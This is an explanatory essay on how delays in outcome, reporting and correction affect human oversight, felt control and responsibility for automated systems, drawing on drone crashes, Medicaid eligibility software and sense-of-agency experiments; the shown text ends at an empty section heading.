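# Human control and responsibility when the consequences of AI decisions are immediate or delayed

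## What can be delayed when a person oversees an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system and has the authority to stop, change or override what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how an overseer can intervene while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision afterwards, or adjust the system so that later results improve.

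How much an overseer can achieve depends a good deal on timing. Some bad decisions cause harm before anyone can intervene. Others go unnoticed for months while the system keeps repeating them.

Oversight runs in a loop, and every step can be delayed. The system makes a decision, meaning only that software selects an output that someone or something then acts on. A consequence follows. The overseer learns of the consequence, judges that something is wrong, and intervenes. The system then behaves differently, and its next decision starts the loop again. A short delay at one step does not guarantee a short delay at the next.

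### A drone and a benefits office

Suppose a delivery drone flies its route by itself while an overseer watches from a base, and its software registers a landing that has not happened and cuts the motors. Something very close to this happened in December 2024 at Amazon's test range in Oregon. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), an MK30 drone shut off its six propellers 217 feet above the ground, and four minutes later another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Bloomberg, citing documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), connected the faulty altitude readings with rain. The NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, as Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* noted, and attributed the crashes to incorrect altitude readings during a software test. Whatever caused the faulty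 readings, an object dropped from 217 feet reaches the ground in roughly four seconds.

Suppose a state computer system that decides who qualifies for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, wrongly refuses eligible people, and officials find out after about 90 days, once appeals have come in. That figure is rough but has some basis in law. States must give people a reasonable time to ask for a hearing, up to 90 days after the notice is mailed (MACPAC, *Federal Requirements and State Options Appeals*, 2018). The agency then ordinarily has 90 days to take final action, according to the regulations printed by the federal publishing office (GPO, 2015). A wrong refusal can therefore stand for about half a year without anybody missing a deadline.

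KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes the case of Marie Noon, who applied in August 2025 and was refused in September. Her attorney blamed software that had failed to register her disability. Michigan approved her benefits in January, about four months after the refusal, according to IBTimes UK's *Medicaid Denials Hit Disabled Americans as $768 Million Deloitte Systems Fail*. Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, denies that any anomaly causes routine refusals of disabled people, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. The system is eligibility software, not a machine-learning model, but the timing would be much the same with either.

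The table defines each interval and gives its rough length in the two examples. The lengths are illustrative, and those for execution delay are assumptions.

| Interval | From | To | Drone | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution delay | A person's instruction or approval | The system's action | A fraction of a second | Overnight, if the system handles cases in batches |
| Outcome delay | The system's decision | Its consequence in the world | About 4 seconds | Close to none: the applicant goes without cover |
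| Reporting delay | The consequence | The overseer learning of it | Seconds, if the overseer is watching | About 90 days |
| Feedback delay | The system's decision | The overseer learning of the consequence (outcome delay plus reporting delay) | Seconds | About 90 days |
| Correction delay | The overseer learning of a fault | A change in the system's behaviour | Minutes to ground the fleet, months to repair the software | Months to years |
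| Correction window | The first moment a fault could be detected | The moment its harm can no longer be prevented or undone | About 4 seconds, if the false landing is the first sign | Months for unpaid bills, far less for a missed treatment |

The length of one of these delays does not determine the length of another. Noon was harmed at once, paying hundreds of dollars for prescriptions and cutting back on doctor visits long before anyone with power over the software had reason to look at her case. Harm can also be years away but foreseeable when someone approves a change, and an overseer can then act without waiting for it. For example, states are now programming changes into the same kind of eligibility system to comply with a 2025 federal law. KFF Health News cites a projection that these changes will remove roughly 7.5 million people from Medicaid by 2034, though because of the law and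 not a software fault.

Repairs can be slow even when the harm is immediate. The US aviation regulator approved Amazon's changes to the MK30, including adjustments to its altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, 86 days after the two drones fell in Oregon. That is nearly as long as the whole feedback delay in the benefits example, although Amazon has said that the crashes were not the main reason it paused flights. Repairs to benefits systems can take even longer. Reversing Noon's refusal corrected one decision, but the correction delay ends only when the system stops making decisions of that kind. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-run Medicaid systems can cost millions, take years to fix* quotes Elizabeth Edwards, an attorney at the National Health Law Program, who said that there is no automatic switch to stop the errors in the meantime.

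The correction window is probably the least intuitive interval, because it can open well before anything goes wrong. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58 and would normally have scanned again around midday. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reported that the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone hit it at 09:49, about two minutes into its flight and about two hours after the window for noticing the crane had opened.

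The crane operator felt the first impact at 09:49. The other drone left the delivery centre seven minutes later, at 09:56, and struck the crane at 09:58, according to the NTSB narrative reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of accident records. The narrative does not include the time when Amazon's own staff found out about the first impact, so it is unclear how much of the seven minutes was reporting delay and how much was correction delay. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after that, with extra visual inspections for obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*.

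A delay of minutes in human oversight matters more as the number of decisions grows. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage, fiber-optic cable* cites Amazon's count of nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, or about four a minute on average. If the drones' shared software had a flaw and the overseers took ten minutes to catch it, about forty more flights would leave in that time.

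### Control, felt control and responsibility

In September 2026 the NTSB published its findings on a drone light show in Orlando at which a drone crashed into a seven-year-old boy. The pilot had failed to update the drones' virtual boundary before take-off, and he continued the show after losing control of 43 of them. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he thought another five or ten minutes with his checklist might have made the difference, and quotes him as saying, "I feel horrible about it for so many different reasons." He had control before take-off, lost much of it during the flight, and felt responsible afterwards, with good reason. People who talk about keeping a human "in control" tend not to distinguish between these things. That does little harm when they all occur within a few minutes, but longer delays separate them, and four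 separate terms become useful.

Actual control is the power to change what the system does or the effects it has. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power, and argue that an overseer has none if the stop button is broken and may have none if an override is possible for only a split second. Felt control, technically called the sense of agency, is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Felt responsibility is how responsible a person believes they are for an outcome, rightly or wrongly. Moral responsibility is how responsible they actually are, and Sterz and colleagues hold that it requires causal power, enough knowledge of the situation, and self-control.

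Felt control has two parts, the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling of agency is the unreflective background sense of "I did that", such as when a person presses a switch and a light comes on. Researchers usually measure it indirectly, most often through temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer in time than they were. They can see this tendency in people's estimates of the interval between the two. The judgement of agency is a person's considered view of whether they caused or controlled an outcome, which they normally give on a rating scale.

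A person's feeling of agency can differ from their judgement of it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people instruct a computer that then acted on their behalf. Participants showed no feeling of agency over the final outcome, but they judged that they had caused it, provided the outcome was meaningful and their instruction was specific.

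Actual control, felt control, felt responsibility and moral responsibility can each occur without the other three, although some of the cleaner cases are invented. Imagine an official in the benefits office whose login allows her to suspend the refusals, and suppose that nobody has ever told her so. She has actual control. She does not feel it, she does not feel responsible, and because she lacks the relevant knowledge she is not morally responsible on Sterz and colleagues' account. (If she ought to have found out, the verdict is less comfortable.)

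Didion and colleagues describe an experiment on felt control by the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues. A participant in a smock stood with arms at their sides while an experimenter behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported feeling some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard instructions that previewed the next movement. They were not answerable for the gestures, and presumably did not feel answerable either. An overseer who pressed a disconnected stop button just as a drone happened to halt by itself would be in much the same position.

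Felt responsibility is harder to isolate. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The software let each group choose from six, four, two or one of the six actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with at least two actions available still felt more responsible than those with one, though nobody could have saved the drone. This is good evidence that people can feel responsible without actual control over the crash, but weaker evidence that they can feel responsible without feeling in control. The groups with a choice also saw a stronger causal link between themselves and the crash, and their choices had mattered in the previous nine situations. A clearer case would be an overseer who watches a drone fall for four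 seconds and feels guilty despite knowing that nothing could have stopped it.

A person can remain morally responsible for a decision's consequences after losing control of the system. Suppose an official approves a change to the eligibility software, knowing that it will refuse some people who qualify, and moves to another department before the refusals come to light. By then he has no access to the system, doesn't feel in control of it, and may not even think about it. He is still responsible for those refusals because he had the power, the knowledge and the self-control when he approved the change. Sterz and colleagues' definition also covers such past events. His responsibility depends on the control he had when he made the decision, which is easy to overlook when feedback takes a long time to arrive.

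### From milliseconds to months

Most experiments on the sense of agency use delays of less than about one second. In real oversight, delays range from minutes to years, except in emergencies like the falling drone. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) reviewed research on the limits in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*. In a simple button-pressing task, temporal binding broke down once the effect came more than 650 milliseconds after the press. In a flight simulator, where participants had to resolve a conflict with another aircraft, it persisted at 2,250 milliseconds. The limit evidently depends on the task, and Limerick and colleagues mention some literature suggesting that binding may operate over longer spans. They also warn that binding may not be a suitable measure for activities on much longer timescales.

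Both examples fall outside this range. The drone's four-second fall is about six times the 650-millisecond limit, and 90 days is about twelve million times it. Temporal binding probably does not mean the same thing over a delay of months. A person who presses a key and hears a tone perceives the interval between them and can perceive it as too short, but an official who reads in December about a refusal from September has to work out the interval from the dates on the file. Judgement-of-agency ratings have no such limit, because researchers can ask people whether they caused something however long ago it happened. After a long delay, though, the answer depends on memory and on what people have learned since.

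## How delay affects the feeling of having caused something

In most experiments on delay and felt control, a person presses a key or clicks a mouse, a tone sounds or a shape appears a fraction of a second later, and the person then rates how far they caused it or estimates when it happened. The only delay is an outcome delay, because the person sees or hears the outcome as it occurs and no machine decides anything in between. In many experiments, many people feel less control as the delay grows, but some people feel more. The reason some people feel more control probably matters more to an overseer than the general pattern does.

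### The comparator model

The standard explanation, stated recently in *How agency shapes behavior and performance* (Karsh, 2026), comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a person presses a key that normally sounds a tone at once. The brain sends a command to the finger and keeps a copy, called the efference copy, which it uses to predict what the person will feel, see and hear, and when. It then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive from the finger and the ears. If they match, the person has the ordinary background feeling of having made the tone. If the tone is 300 milliseconds late, the mismatch weakens that feeling.

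People are not aware of any of this, as Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues (2020) note in *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency*. But they are aware of some of the other things that inform a considered judgement of agency, such as their intentions and their knowledge of the equipment. A person can therefore feel less strongly that they caused the tone and still correctly say that they did.

In this model, timing affects the feeling of control only through the mismatch between the expected and actual time, so someone who expects a lamp to take a second to light should feel less control if it lights instantly. A rival idea is that people feel more control over events that closely follow their actions, whatever timing they expected. Psychologists call this closeness in time temporal contiguity. The two ideas usually cannot be told apart, because people expect most things to happen at once, so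 a late outcome is also unexpected. Separating them takes an experiment that changes what people expect.

### Measuring temporal binding

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras first measured temporal binding in 2002, using the Libet clock. Participants watch a clock hand that completes a rotation every 2,560 milliseconds. They press a button whenever they like, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. They then report where the hand was at the press or, on other trials, at the tone. They also do this for presses without a tone and tones without a press, which gives a baseline for the errors in their estimates.

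*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) reproduces the results of an experiment by Haggard's team. When people pressed a button and then heard a tone, the press seemed 15 milliseconds later than it did alone and the tone seemed 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval between them seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. The team also used a magnetic pulse over the brain to make the hand twitch without the person intending it. The twitch then seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed 58 milliseconds longer. The team concluded that intention makes an action and its effect seem closer together in time.

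The other method, interval estimation, asks people how long the gap was. Muth, Wirth and Kunde (2020), in *Temporal binding past the Libet clock*, point out that this gives only the total shift, while the clock separates the shift of the action from the shift of the effect. But people have to watch the clock, so it is poorly suited to tasks with visual effects, and an overseer watching a screen could hardly watch it as well. Muth and colleagues built a substitute that uses spoken letters and found binding with it.

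Interval estimates can be a misleading measure of felt control when delays vary. In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues (2020) had 60 students press a key in response to a row of digits, and a coloured circle appeared 500 to 1,250 milliseconds later. The students then held down the space bar for as long as the gap had seemed to last. They underestimated a gap of 500 milliseconds by about 130 milliseconds and a gap of 1,250 by 670. If underestimation measured felt control, the students would have felt about five times as much control over the circle after the longer gap as after the shorter one.

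Most of the apparent growth in binding almost certainly came from a general habit of underestimating longer intervals. On some trials, the students watched a circle follow a row of zeros without pressing anything. In one block, they underestimated the shortest gap on these trials by 49 milliseconds and the longest by 542. The effect of acting, measured as the difference between trials with and without a press, grew only from 86 to 128 milliseconds in that block. Any claim that binding rises or falls with delay therefore needs a no-action comparison at every delay.

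### What happens to ratings as the delay grows

*Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues, 2024) offers some of the clearest evidence that longer delays lower the judgement of agency. In an online experiment, 93 people pressed the space bar, heard a tone 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900 milliseconds later, and rated their agency on a nine-point scale. Ratings were about 0.9 points lower at 500 milliseconds than at 100, and about 1.4 points lower at 900.

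The experiment studied depersonalisation, the experience of feeling detached from one's own self and body, and 46 of the 93 participants had it often. Their ratings were more sensitive to delay than those of the other 47, whose ratings differed reliably only between the shortest and longest delays. It is therefore much less certain that ratings fall steadily with delay in people in general.

Delay made much less difference in a second experiment by Van den Bussche and colleagues, which kept the digits and the circle but asked 58 people after each trial how strongly they agreed that they had caused the circle to appear. Average ratings on the nine-point scale were 5.63 at 500 milliseconds, 5.51 at 750, 5.38 at 1,000 and 5.28 at 1,250. The decline was statistically reliable but very small. The average rating on trials without a key press was 2.56, so pressing the key affected ratings about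 eight times as much as increasing the delay from 500 to 1,250 milliseconds.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Ciaunica and colleagues included a nearly immediate delay of 100 milliseconds, and more than half of the fall they measured had happened by 500 milliseconds. Van den Bussche and colleagues tested no delay shorter than 500 milliseconds. Felt control may drop quickly as an effect stops seeming immediate and then decline slowly, although a comparison between different people doing different tasks can only suggest this. Felt control certainly can't keep falling at a constant rate. At the average rate that Ciaunica and colleagues measured, it would go from the top of the scale to the bottom in less than five seconds, but people who post a letter do not doubt two days later that they sent it.

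The same delay can also affect the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency differently. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) tested 70 adults in virtual reality, where pressing a button lit a bulb after 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds. On half of the trials, an experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto the button. After each trial, participants estimated the delay by choosing one of five durations and rated from one to five how much they had caused the bulb to light.

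Half of the participants had virtual hands that moved with their real ones, which made the set-up more realistic. In this group binding, the indirect sign of agency, appeared at 200 milliseconds, disappeared at 400 and reversed at 600, where people judged the interval to be shorter when the experimenter had moved their finger than when they had moved it themselves. Their ratings of having caused the light didn't change reliably with delay. But Mariano and colleagues had chosen the number of participants to detect a fairly large effect, so they could easily have missed a decline in ratings as slight as the one in Van den Bussche and colleagues' experiment. The other participants, whose virtual hands stayed still, showed no binding at any delay, and their ratings were slightly higher at 200 milliseconds than at 600.

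### People who expect a late outcome

*Was it me when it happened too early?* (Haering and Kiesel, 2015) reports the experiment that best separates expectation from delay. Thirty-six people clicked on the nose of a cartoon moose, which then bellowed. In 94 trials before the test began, the moose always bellowed immediately for one group and after 250 milliseconds for the other. Nobody told the participants about delays.

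In the test blocks, the bellow came at the group's usual delay on half of the trials. On the other half, it came at a different delay between 0 and 250 milliseconds after the click, 1,250 milliseconds after it, or shortly before it. Haering and Kiesel told participants that the click usually caused the bellow but that Edgar would sometimes bellow of his own accord. After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 100 per cent whether their click had caused the bellow.

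Among people used to an immediate bellow, the feeling of control fell by about 9 percentage points for every 100 milliseconds of delay. Among people used to a delayed bellow, it rose by about 14 points for every 100 milliseconds, so an instant response felt the least like their own doing, even though a designer would normally consider it ideal. The two slopes did not differ reliably in size. Haering and Kiesel concluded that the feeling of control depended only on how far the timing departed from what people were used to, not on how soon the bellow followed their action.

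Expectation evidently reversed the usual pattern. But 36 people and a range of a quarter of a second are not enough to conclude that closeness in time has no effect. Failing to find a difference between two slopes in a small sample does not show that they are equal.

Haering and Kiesel also discuss a conflicting result. Dewey and Carr (2013) trained people to expect a tone 600 milliseconds after their key press, then tested them in pairs, where either person might have produced the tone. People still felt more agency when the tone came soon after their own press. Haering and Kiesel suspect that the change of setting stopped participants from using what they had learned. If so, an overseer who gets used to a system's timing in training may not carry that expectation over to the job, though none of these experiments involved oversight.

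In the moose experiment, the unusually long delay of 1,250 milliseconds produced ratings of only 22 per cent in the group used to immediate effects and 29 per cent in the other. In Van den Bussche and colleagues' experiment, the same delay produced an average rating of 5.28 out of 9, slightly above the middle of the scale. Differences in the tasks, questions and instructions may account for some of the gap, but the rarity of the delay may also matter. Participants in the moose experiment otherwise heard Edgar within a quarter of a second, while 1,250 milliseconds was one of four equally ordinary delays for those waiting for a circle.

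An experiment by Stetson and colleagues, cited by Haering and Kiesel, may help explain how a person could come to feel that they did not cause an instant effect. People got used to hearing a tone 135 milliseconds after they pressed a key. When the tone then came sooner, at up to 64 milliseconds after the press, they mostly perceived it as having come before the press. For people used to a delay of 35 milliseconds, this happened at gaps of up to 20 milliseconds. The brain seems to adjust its sense of "now" to the usual delay, so an effect that comes sooner than usual can appear to precede its cause.

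### Austrian and Mongolian students

*When time does not matter* (Bart, Sharavdorj and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with longer delays and far more people, 140 students at an Austrian university and 153 at the National University of Mongolia. The students pressed the space bar when a cloud appeared, which produced a flash of lightning either immediately or after 600 milliseconds. Once they were used to this, the flash came after 0, 150, 300, 450 or 600 milliseconds, and they rated their control over it from 0 to 100 per cent.

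The Austrian sample largely repeated the moose result. Among students used to an immediate flash, felt control fell by about 8 points per 100 milliseconds of delay. Among students used to the late flash, it rose by only about 3 points per 100 milliseconds. Most of that rise came at the shorter delays, and ratings at 300, 450 and 600 milliseconds did not differ reliably. Bart and colleagues infer that a shorter delay still increased felt control in the second group, which partly offset the effect of expecting a late flash.

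We can roughly estimate the separate effects of closeness in time and expectation by assuming that each adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per 100 milliseconds. For students used to an immediate flash, the two effects work in the same direction and total 8 points. For students used to a late flash, they work in opposite directions, and expectation is stronger by 3 points. Expectation would therefore be worth about 5.5 points and closeness about 2.5. The levelling-off means that neither effect is really linear, so these figures are only a guide, but expectation seems to have mattered about twice as much as delay itself. The same calculation for the moose experiment gives closeness a value slightly below zero, which is more likely to be noise from a small sample than evidence that a prompt result weakens the feeling of having caused it.

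Timing barely affected the Mongolian students' ratings. Across the 600-millisecond range, ratings changed by about 6 points in the group used to an immediate flash and 2 points in the other group, with no reliable difference between any two delays. The Mongolian students also felt more control overall, averaging 86.5 per cent against 67 per cent for the Austrian students. An earlier comparison of the two countries, *It Was Me* (2019), found that ratings of authorship fell with longer intervals among Austrian participants but not among Mongolian ones.

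Bart and colleagues attribute the difference to ideas of time, which they describe as linear in the West and cyclical in parts of Asia. This is speculative, because their experiment did not measure participants' ideas of time, and they acknowledge that Japanese participants in other studies do respond to delay. They also suggest that 600 milliseconds may be too short to seem late to the Mongolian students, who might respond to delays of several seconds. Whatever the explanation, engineers cannot assume that delay affects everyone's feeling of control in the same way.

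Felt control was also a poor guide to actual control. In Bart and colleagues' experiment, the key press caused the flash every time, so the students had complete control at every delay. The suggestion that the computer sometimes produced the flash was untrue. The Austrian students felt about two-thirds of full control on average, and how much they felt on a given trial depended on whether the flash came at its usual time.

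### A formula for expectation

Legaspi and Toyoizumi turned this reasoning into mathematics. In their model the brain receives a noisy signal of when the action happened and another of when the outcome happened. It also has a prior belief about whether the action causes the outcome, and an expectation of how long the outcome should take. It combines these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. They call the result the confidence in the causal estimate, or CCE, and propose it as a measure of the feeling of agency. With their symbols simplified, it is

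CCE = K × S(x), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

x = ln[ p/(1 − p) × T/(s√(2π)) ] − (d − m)² / (2s²)

Here d is the interval the person senses between action and outcome, m is the interval they expect, and p is their prior belief that the action causes the outcome. T is the length of the period considered, and s is the overall uncertainty about timing. s² is the sum of the squares of the noise in sensing the action, the noise in sensing the outcome, and the spread of the expected delay. K depends only on these three uncertainties and grows as the signals become more precise. S(x) is the probability, after the event, that the action was the cause. Delay affects this probability only through (d − m)², the squared difference between the sensed and expected intervals.

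For a voluntary key press, Legaspi and Toyoizumi set the noise at 66 milliseconds for the action and 72 for the tone, and the spread of the expected delay at 10, which makes s about 98. The expected delay is 230 milliseconds, p is 0.9 and T is 250. The first part of x is therefore 2.21.

A tone that arrives after 250 milliseconds is 20 milliseconds later than expected. The second part of x is then only 0.02 and S(x) is 0.90, so the person is as confident as before. A tone that arrives after 600 milliseconds is 370 milliseconds late. The square of 370 is 136,900, and dividing it by 2s², or about 19,280, gives 7.10. So x is 2.21 minus 7.10, or −4.89, and S(x) falls to 0.007. In the next case, the person has learned to expect a delay of 600 milliseconds, and everything else stays the same.

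| Expected delay | Tone after 250 ms | Tone after 600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 230 ms | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 600 ms | 0.016 | 0.90 |

The entries are values of S(x). K is the same in all four cases, so CCE is proportional to S(x). A person loses all feeling of agency when they expect a short delay and get a long one, or expect a long delay and get a short one. This is an extreme form of the pattern in the moose experiment.

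This prediction is too extreme to be realistic. Austrian students who were used to a delay of 600 milliseconds lowered their ratings by only about 18 points out of 100 when the flash came at once. Part of the mismatch comes from the 10-millisecond spread, which describes a person with a very exact idea of when the tone is due. Legaspi and Toyoizumi chose it to fit experiments in which the tone came after 250 milliseconds. Someone who had experienced a range of delays would have a wider spread and a gentler decline. The students were also giving considered ratings, while CCE is supposed to describe the feeling that comes before them. A harder problem is that the formula has no term for closeness in time, which seems to have affected the Austrian students' ratings.

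The model does explain the odd result with the twitching hand. On average, people sense an involuntary twitch 83 milliseconds late and a voluntary press 6 milliseconds late, so the tone seems to follow the twitch by about 182 milliseconds and the press by about 259. If the brain takes the movement for the cause in both cases, it shifts its estimate towards the expected 230 milliseconds, which lengthens the gap after a twitch and shortens the gap after a press. Both shifts are in the right direction, but the formula gives an average shortening of just under 30 milliseconds for the voluntary press, about half of what Haggard's team measured.

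### Whether binding measures agency at all

In this account, binding depends on the belief that one event caused the other, and intention is not essential. A good deal of evidence supports this. Hoerl and colleagues list experiments in which people perceived a shortened interval after watching somebody else press a button, after an experimenter pushed their finger down, and after a machine pressed the button by itself. In the last case, nobody could have felt that they were acting. They propose that binding always reflects a belief in cause and effect, because people assume that causes and effects lie close together in time and their perception shifts to match.

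The main difficulty for this proposal is that binding is often stronger when people act for themselves. One response is that binding has two mechanisms, a causal one that always operates and an additional one for voluntary action. Hoerl and colleagues prefer a single mechanism. Acting is a good way to find out what causes what, so a person who presses the button has better grounds for believing that it makes the tone than a person who watches. That stronger belief would produce stronger binding. This explanation is simpler, but it makes the two accounts hard to distinguish, because nearly anything that increases a person's involvement should also increase their confidence about the cause.

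*Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) provides separate evidence against the comparator model as an explanation of binding. Participants pressed a left or right key to produce a high or low tone. In one condition each key always produced the same tone, so participants could predict it. In another the tone was random. If binding came from a match between predicted and actual sensations, it should have been stronger with predictable tones, but it was not. A further experiment, in which the tone sometimes broke a rule that participants had just learned, gave the same result. Participants could still predict when the tone would come, so the results are compatible with a comparison of predicted and actual times, but not with the detailed forecast of sensations that the model describes.

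Ciaunica and colleagues' experiment raises a more practical doubt about whether binding measures felt control. The same people provided both binding measurements and agency ratings, and every delay had a comparison condition of two tones without a key press. Binding was about 70 milliseconds greater at delays of 500 to 900 milliseconds than at 100, while agency ratings fell over the same range. In the virtual-reality experiment, binding vanished with delay while ratings held steady. If binding measured felt control, it would be strange for it to rise with delay in one study and vanish in the other, without people's ratings following it in either.

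Binding alone is therefore weak evidence about felt control. It is weaker still when a machine carries out the action, because a person can perceive the interval between two events as shorter just by believing that the machine caused the second. Ratings also have faults, including sensitivity to the wording of the question, but they are at least reports of felt control.

### Delays of seconds, days and months

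The longest delay in any of these experiments is 1.25 seconds. Some of the findings may apply to longer delays, but others probably do not.

The comparator is a poor candidate for explaining how people come to feel they caused a delayed consequence, because it compares predicted sensations with actual ones. An official who approves a change to eligibility software has few sensations to predict beyond a click and a message that the change has been saved. The message appears on time, as predicted, and the official correctly feels that they saved a change. The comparison doesn't include the applicants who will lose their cover, and when the first appeal arrives three months later, there is probably no trace of the prediction left to compare it with.

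The role of expectation is more likely to extend to long delays, because people can form expectations about months as readily as about milliseconds, and because expectation also affects judgements about causes other than one's own movements. Haering and Kiesel describe an experiment by Buehner and McGregor (2006) in which people watched a marble run down a board and switch on a light at the bottom. They learned that it ran more slowly when the board was nearly flat. The experimenters then covered the board and asked people to judge whether the hidden marble had caused the light to come on. When the board was nearly flat, people were more confident that it had if the light came on after a long delay than after a short one, because they knew the marble would take longer to reach the switch.

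Knowing how long a delay to expect is important in slow systems because people can hardly learn it by repetition. Haering and Kiesel's participants had 94 trials, which took a few minutes, to get used to a delay of a quarter of a second. An official who approved one change at a time and waited 90 days for each result would need 23 years to complete as many. In practice, many cases run side by side, and somebody can tell the official how long appeals take. In experiments that Haering and Kiesel also summarise, Buehner and May found that instructions which made a delay plausible reduced its effect on judgements of cause, and in one study eliminated it.

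Expectations about delay can also mislead. Suppose an official has learned that faults in the eligibility software come to light after about three months, and a complaint arrives five days after a change. As with the marble, the complaint will seem too early to be a result of the change, and the official may look for another cause. But a wrong refusal harms the applicant on the day it takes effect, and the applicant may complain within days. Three months is the usual reporting delay, and an overseer who mistakes it for the outcome delay will discount the earliest warnings, which are the most useful.

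Real delays also vary far more than laboratory ones. In Legaspi and Toyoizumi's example, a tone that is 370 milliseconds late cuts the odds that the key press caused it by a factor of about 1,200, because the person knows so precisely when to expect it. It stretches the formula well beyond its purpose, but if an official expects a faulty refusal to surface after 90 days, give or take 40, one that surfaces after 60 days lowers the odds by only a quarter. When the expectation is this loose, the timing of an outcome carries little information about its cause, and the official's conclusion will depend mostly on p, their prior belief about their own part in it.

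## Felt control when a machine carries out the action

An overseer's sense of control over an outcome depends on how much of the work a machine did. Suppose the overseer of a delivery drone chooses a landing spot and presses a button, and the drone starts to descend one second later. The next day, the software chooses the spot and the overseer presses the same button to confirm it. The drone starts to descend after the same one-second delay, but the overseer will probably feel less in control than the day before.

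*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes felt control as developing along a chain from intention to action to effect. A person who switches on a lamp forms the intention, acts, and sees the effect. Automation can take over any part of this chain, and it can do so without adding any delay. If software makes the choice, the person no longer chooses between options, and the ease of choosing seems to contribute to felt control before anything has happened. If software carries out the action, it becomes a second possible cause of the effect, and the person may find the effect harder to predict.

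### Giving orders to a person and to a computer

Didion and colleagues modelled their experiments on an earlier one about people instructing other people. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, tested 28 volunteers in pairs. One member of each pair, the leader, pressed a key whenever they chose, and a tone followed 100 to 600 milliseconds later. The other member, the follower, pressed a key as quickly as possible after hearing the tone. One of them then estimated either the gap between the leader's press and the tone or the gap between the tone and the follower's press. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both gaps, as if they felt some agency over what the follower did.

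In a second experiment, the follower's press produced another tone after a further 100 to 600 milliseconds. Leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of this gap, and neither group showed any sign of binding. Pfister and colleagues suggest that the leaders showed none because they knew somebody else had caused the tone, because it came too long after their own press, or because too much had happened in between. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because all three applied to every leader on every trial.

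The evidence that leaders felt agency over the follower's response is also weaker than it looks. Pfister and colleagues compared leaders with followers but not with people who merely watched. In the first experiment, people clearly underestimated every gap except when followers judged the gap before their own reactions, so the difference may come as much from the followers as from the leaders. Also, only the leaders could choose when to press.

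Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Their first online study included 35 people in the analysis. On half of the trials, participants pressed an arrow key to choose up, down, left or right. On the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. They heard a beep 200 to 700 milliseconds after the key press. After another 300 to 700 milliseconds, a synthetic voice said the direction, and 200 to 700 milliseconds after that, a square on the screen moved that way.

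Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, which is the usual binding result. They did not reliably underestimate or overestimate the gap between the beep and the voice, but they overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference.

In the first study, the square's movement had no consequences, and the beep came between the participant's key press and the computer's response. The second study, which analyzed data from 47 people, fixed both problems. A ghost-like game character replaced the square and won or lost 10 points by moving left or right. The voice responded directly to the key press after 300 to 700 milliseconds, and the character moved 200 to 600 milliseconds later.

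This time participants did bind the computer's response to their own action. After a correction for the length of the gap, they judged the execution delay, between the press and the voice, to be 42 milliseconds too short on average. They judged the outcome delay, between the voice and the movement, to be 31 milliseconds too long, which did not differ reliably from zero. Didion and colleagues concluded that people felt agency over the computer's response but not over the outcome.

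Participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement. They mostly claimed control when they had chosen the direction and mostly denied it when the computer had, whether they won or lost points. Pressing the space bar started the movement but did not affect where the character went, so their ratings followed their actual control over the points. Their time estimates were similar whether or not they had chosen the direction.

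The judgements are easier to interpret than the binding results. Didion and colleagues used regression to remove the effect of interval length and analysed the remaining errors. These errors average about zero across the data set, so if one gap comes out short, another has to come out long. The figures of 42 and 31 milliseconds therefore show only that people shortened one gap relative to the other, not how either compares with a gap between two events they had no part in. Didion and colleagues report that the uncorrected errors followed a similar pattern, which helps, but neither study had a condition without a key press.

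Participants also never estimated the full time between their own press and the character's movement. The interval that showed no binding was between two things the computer did. People might have felt some agency over the movement if the question had included their own action.

### When the autopilot makes the choice

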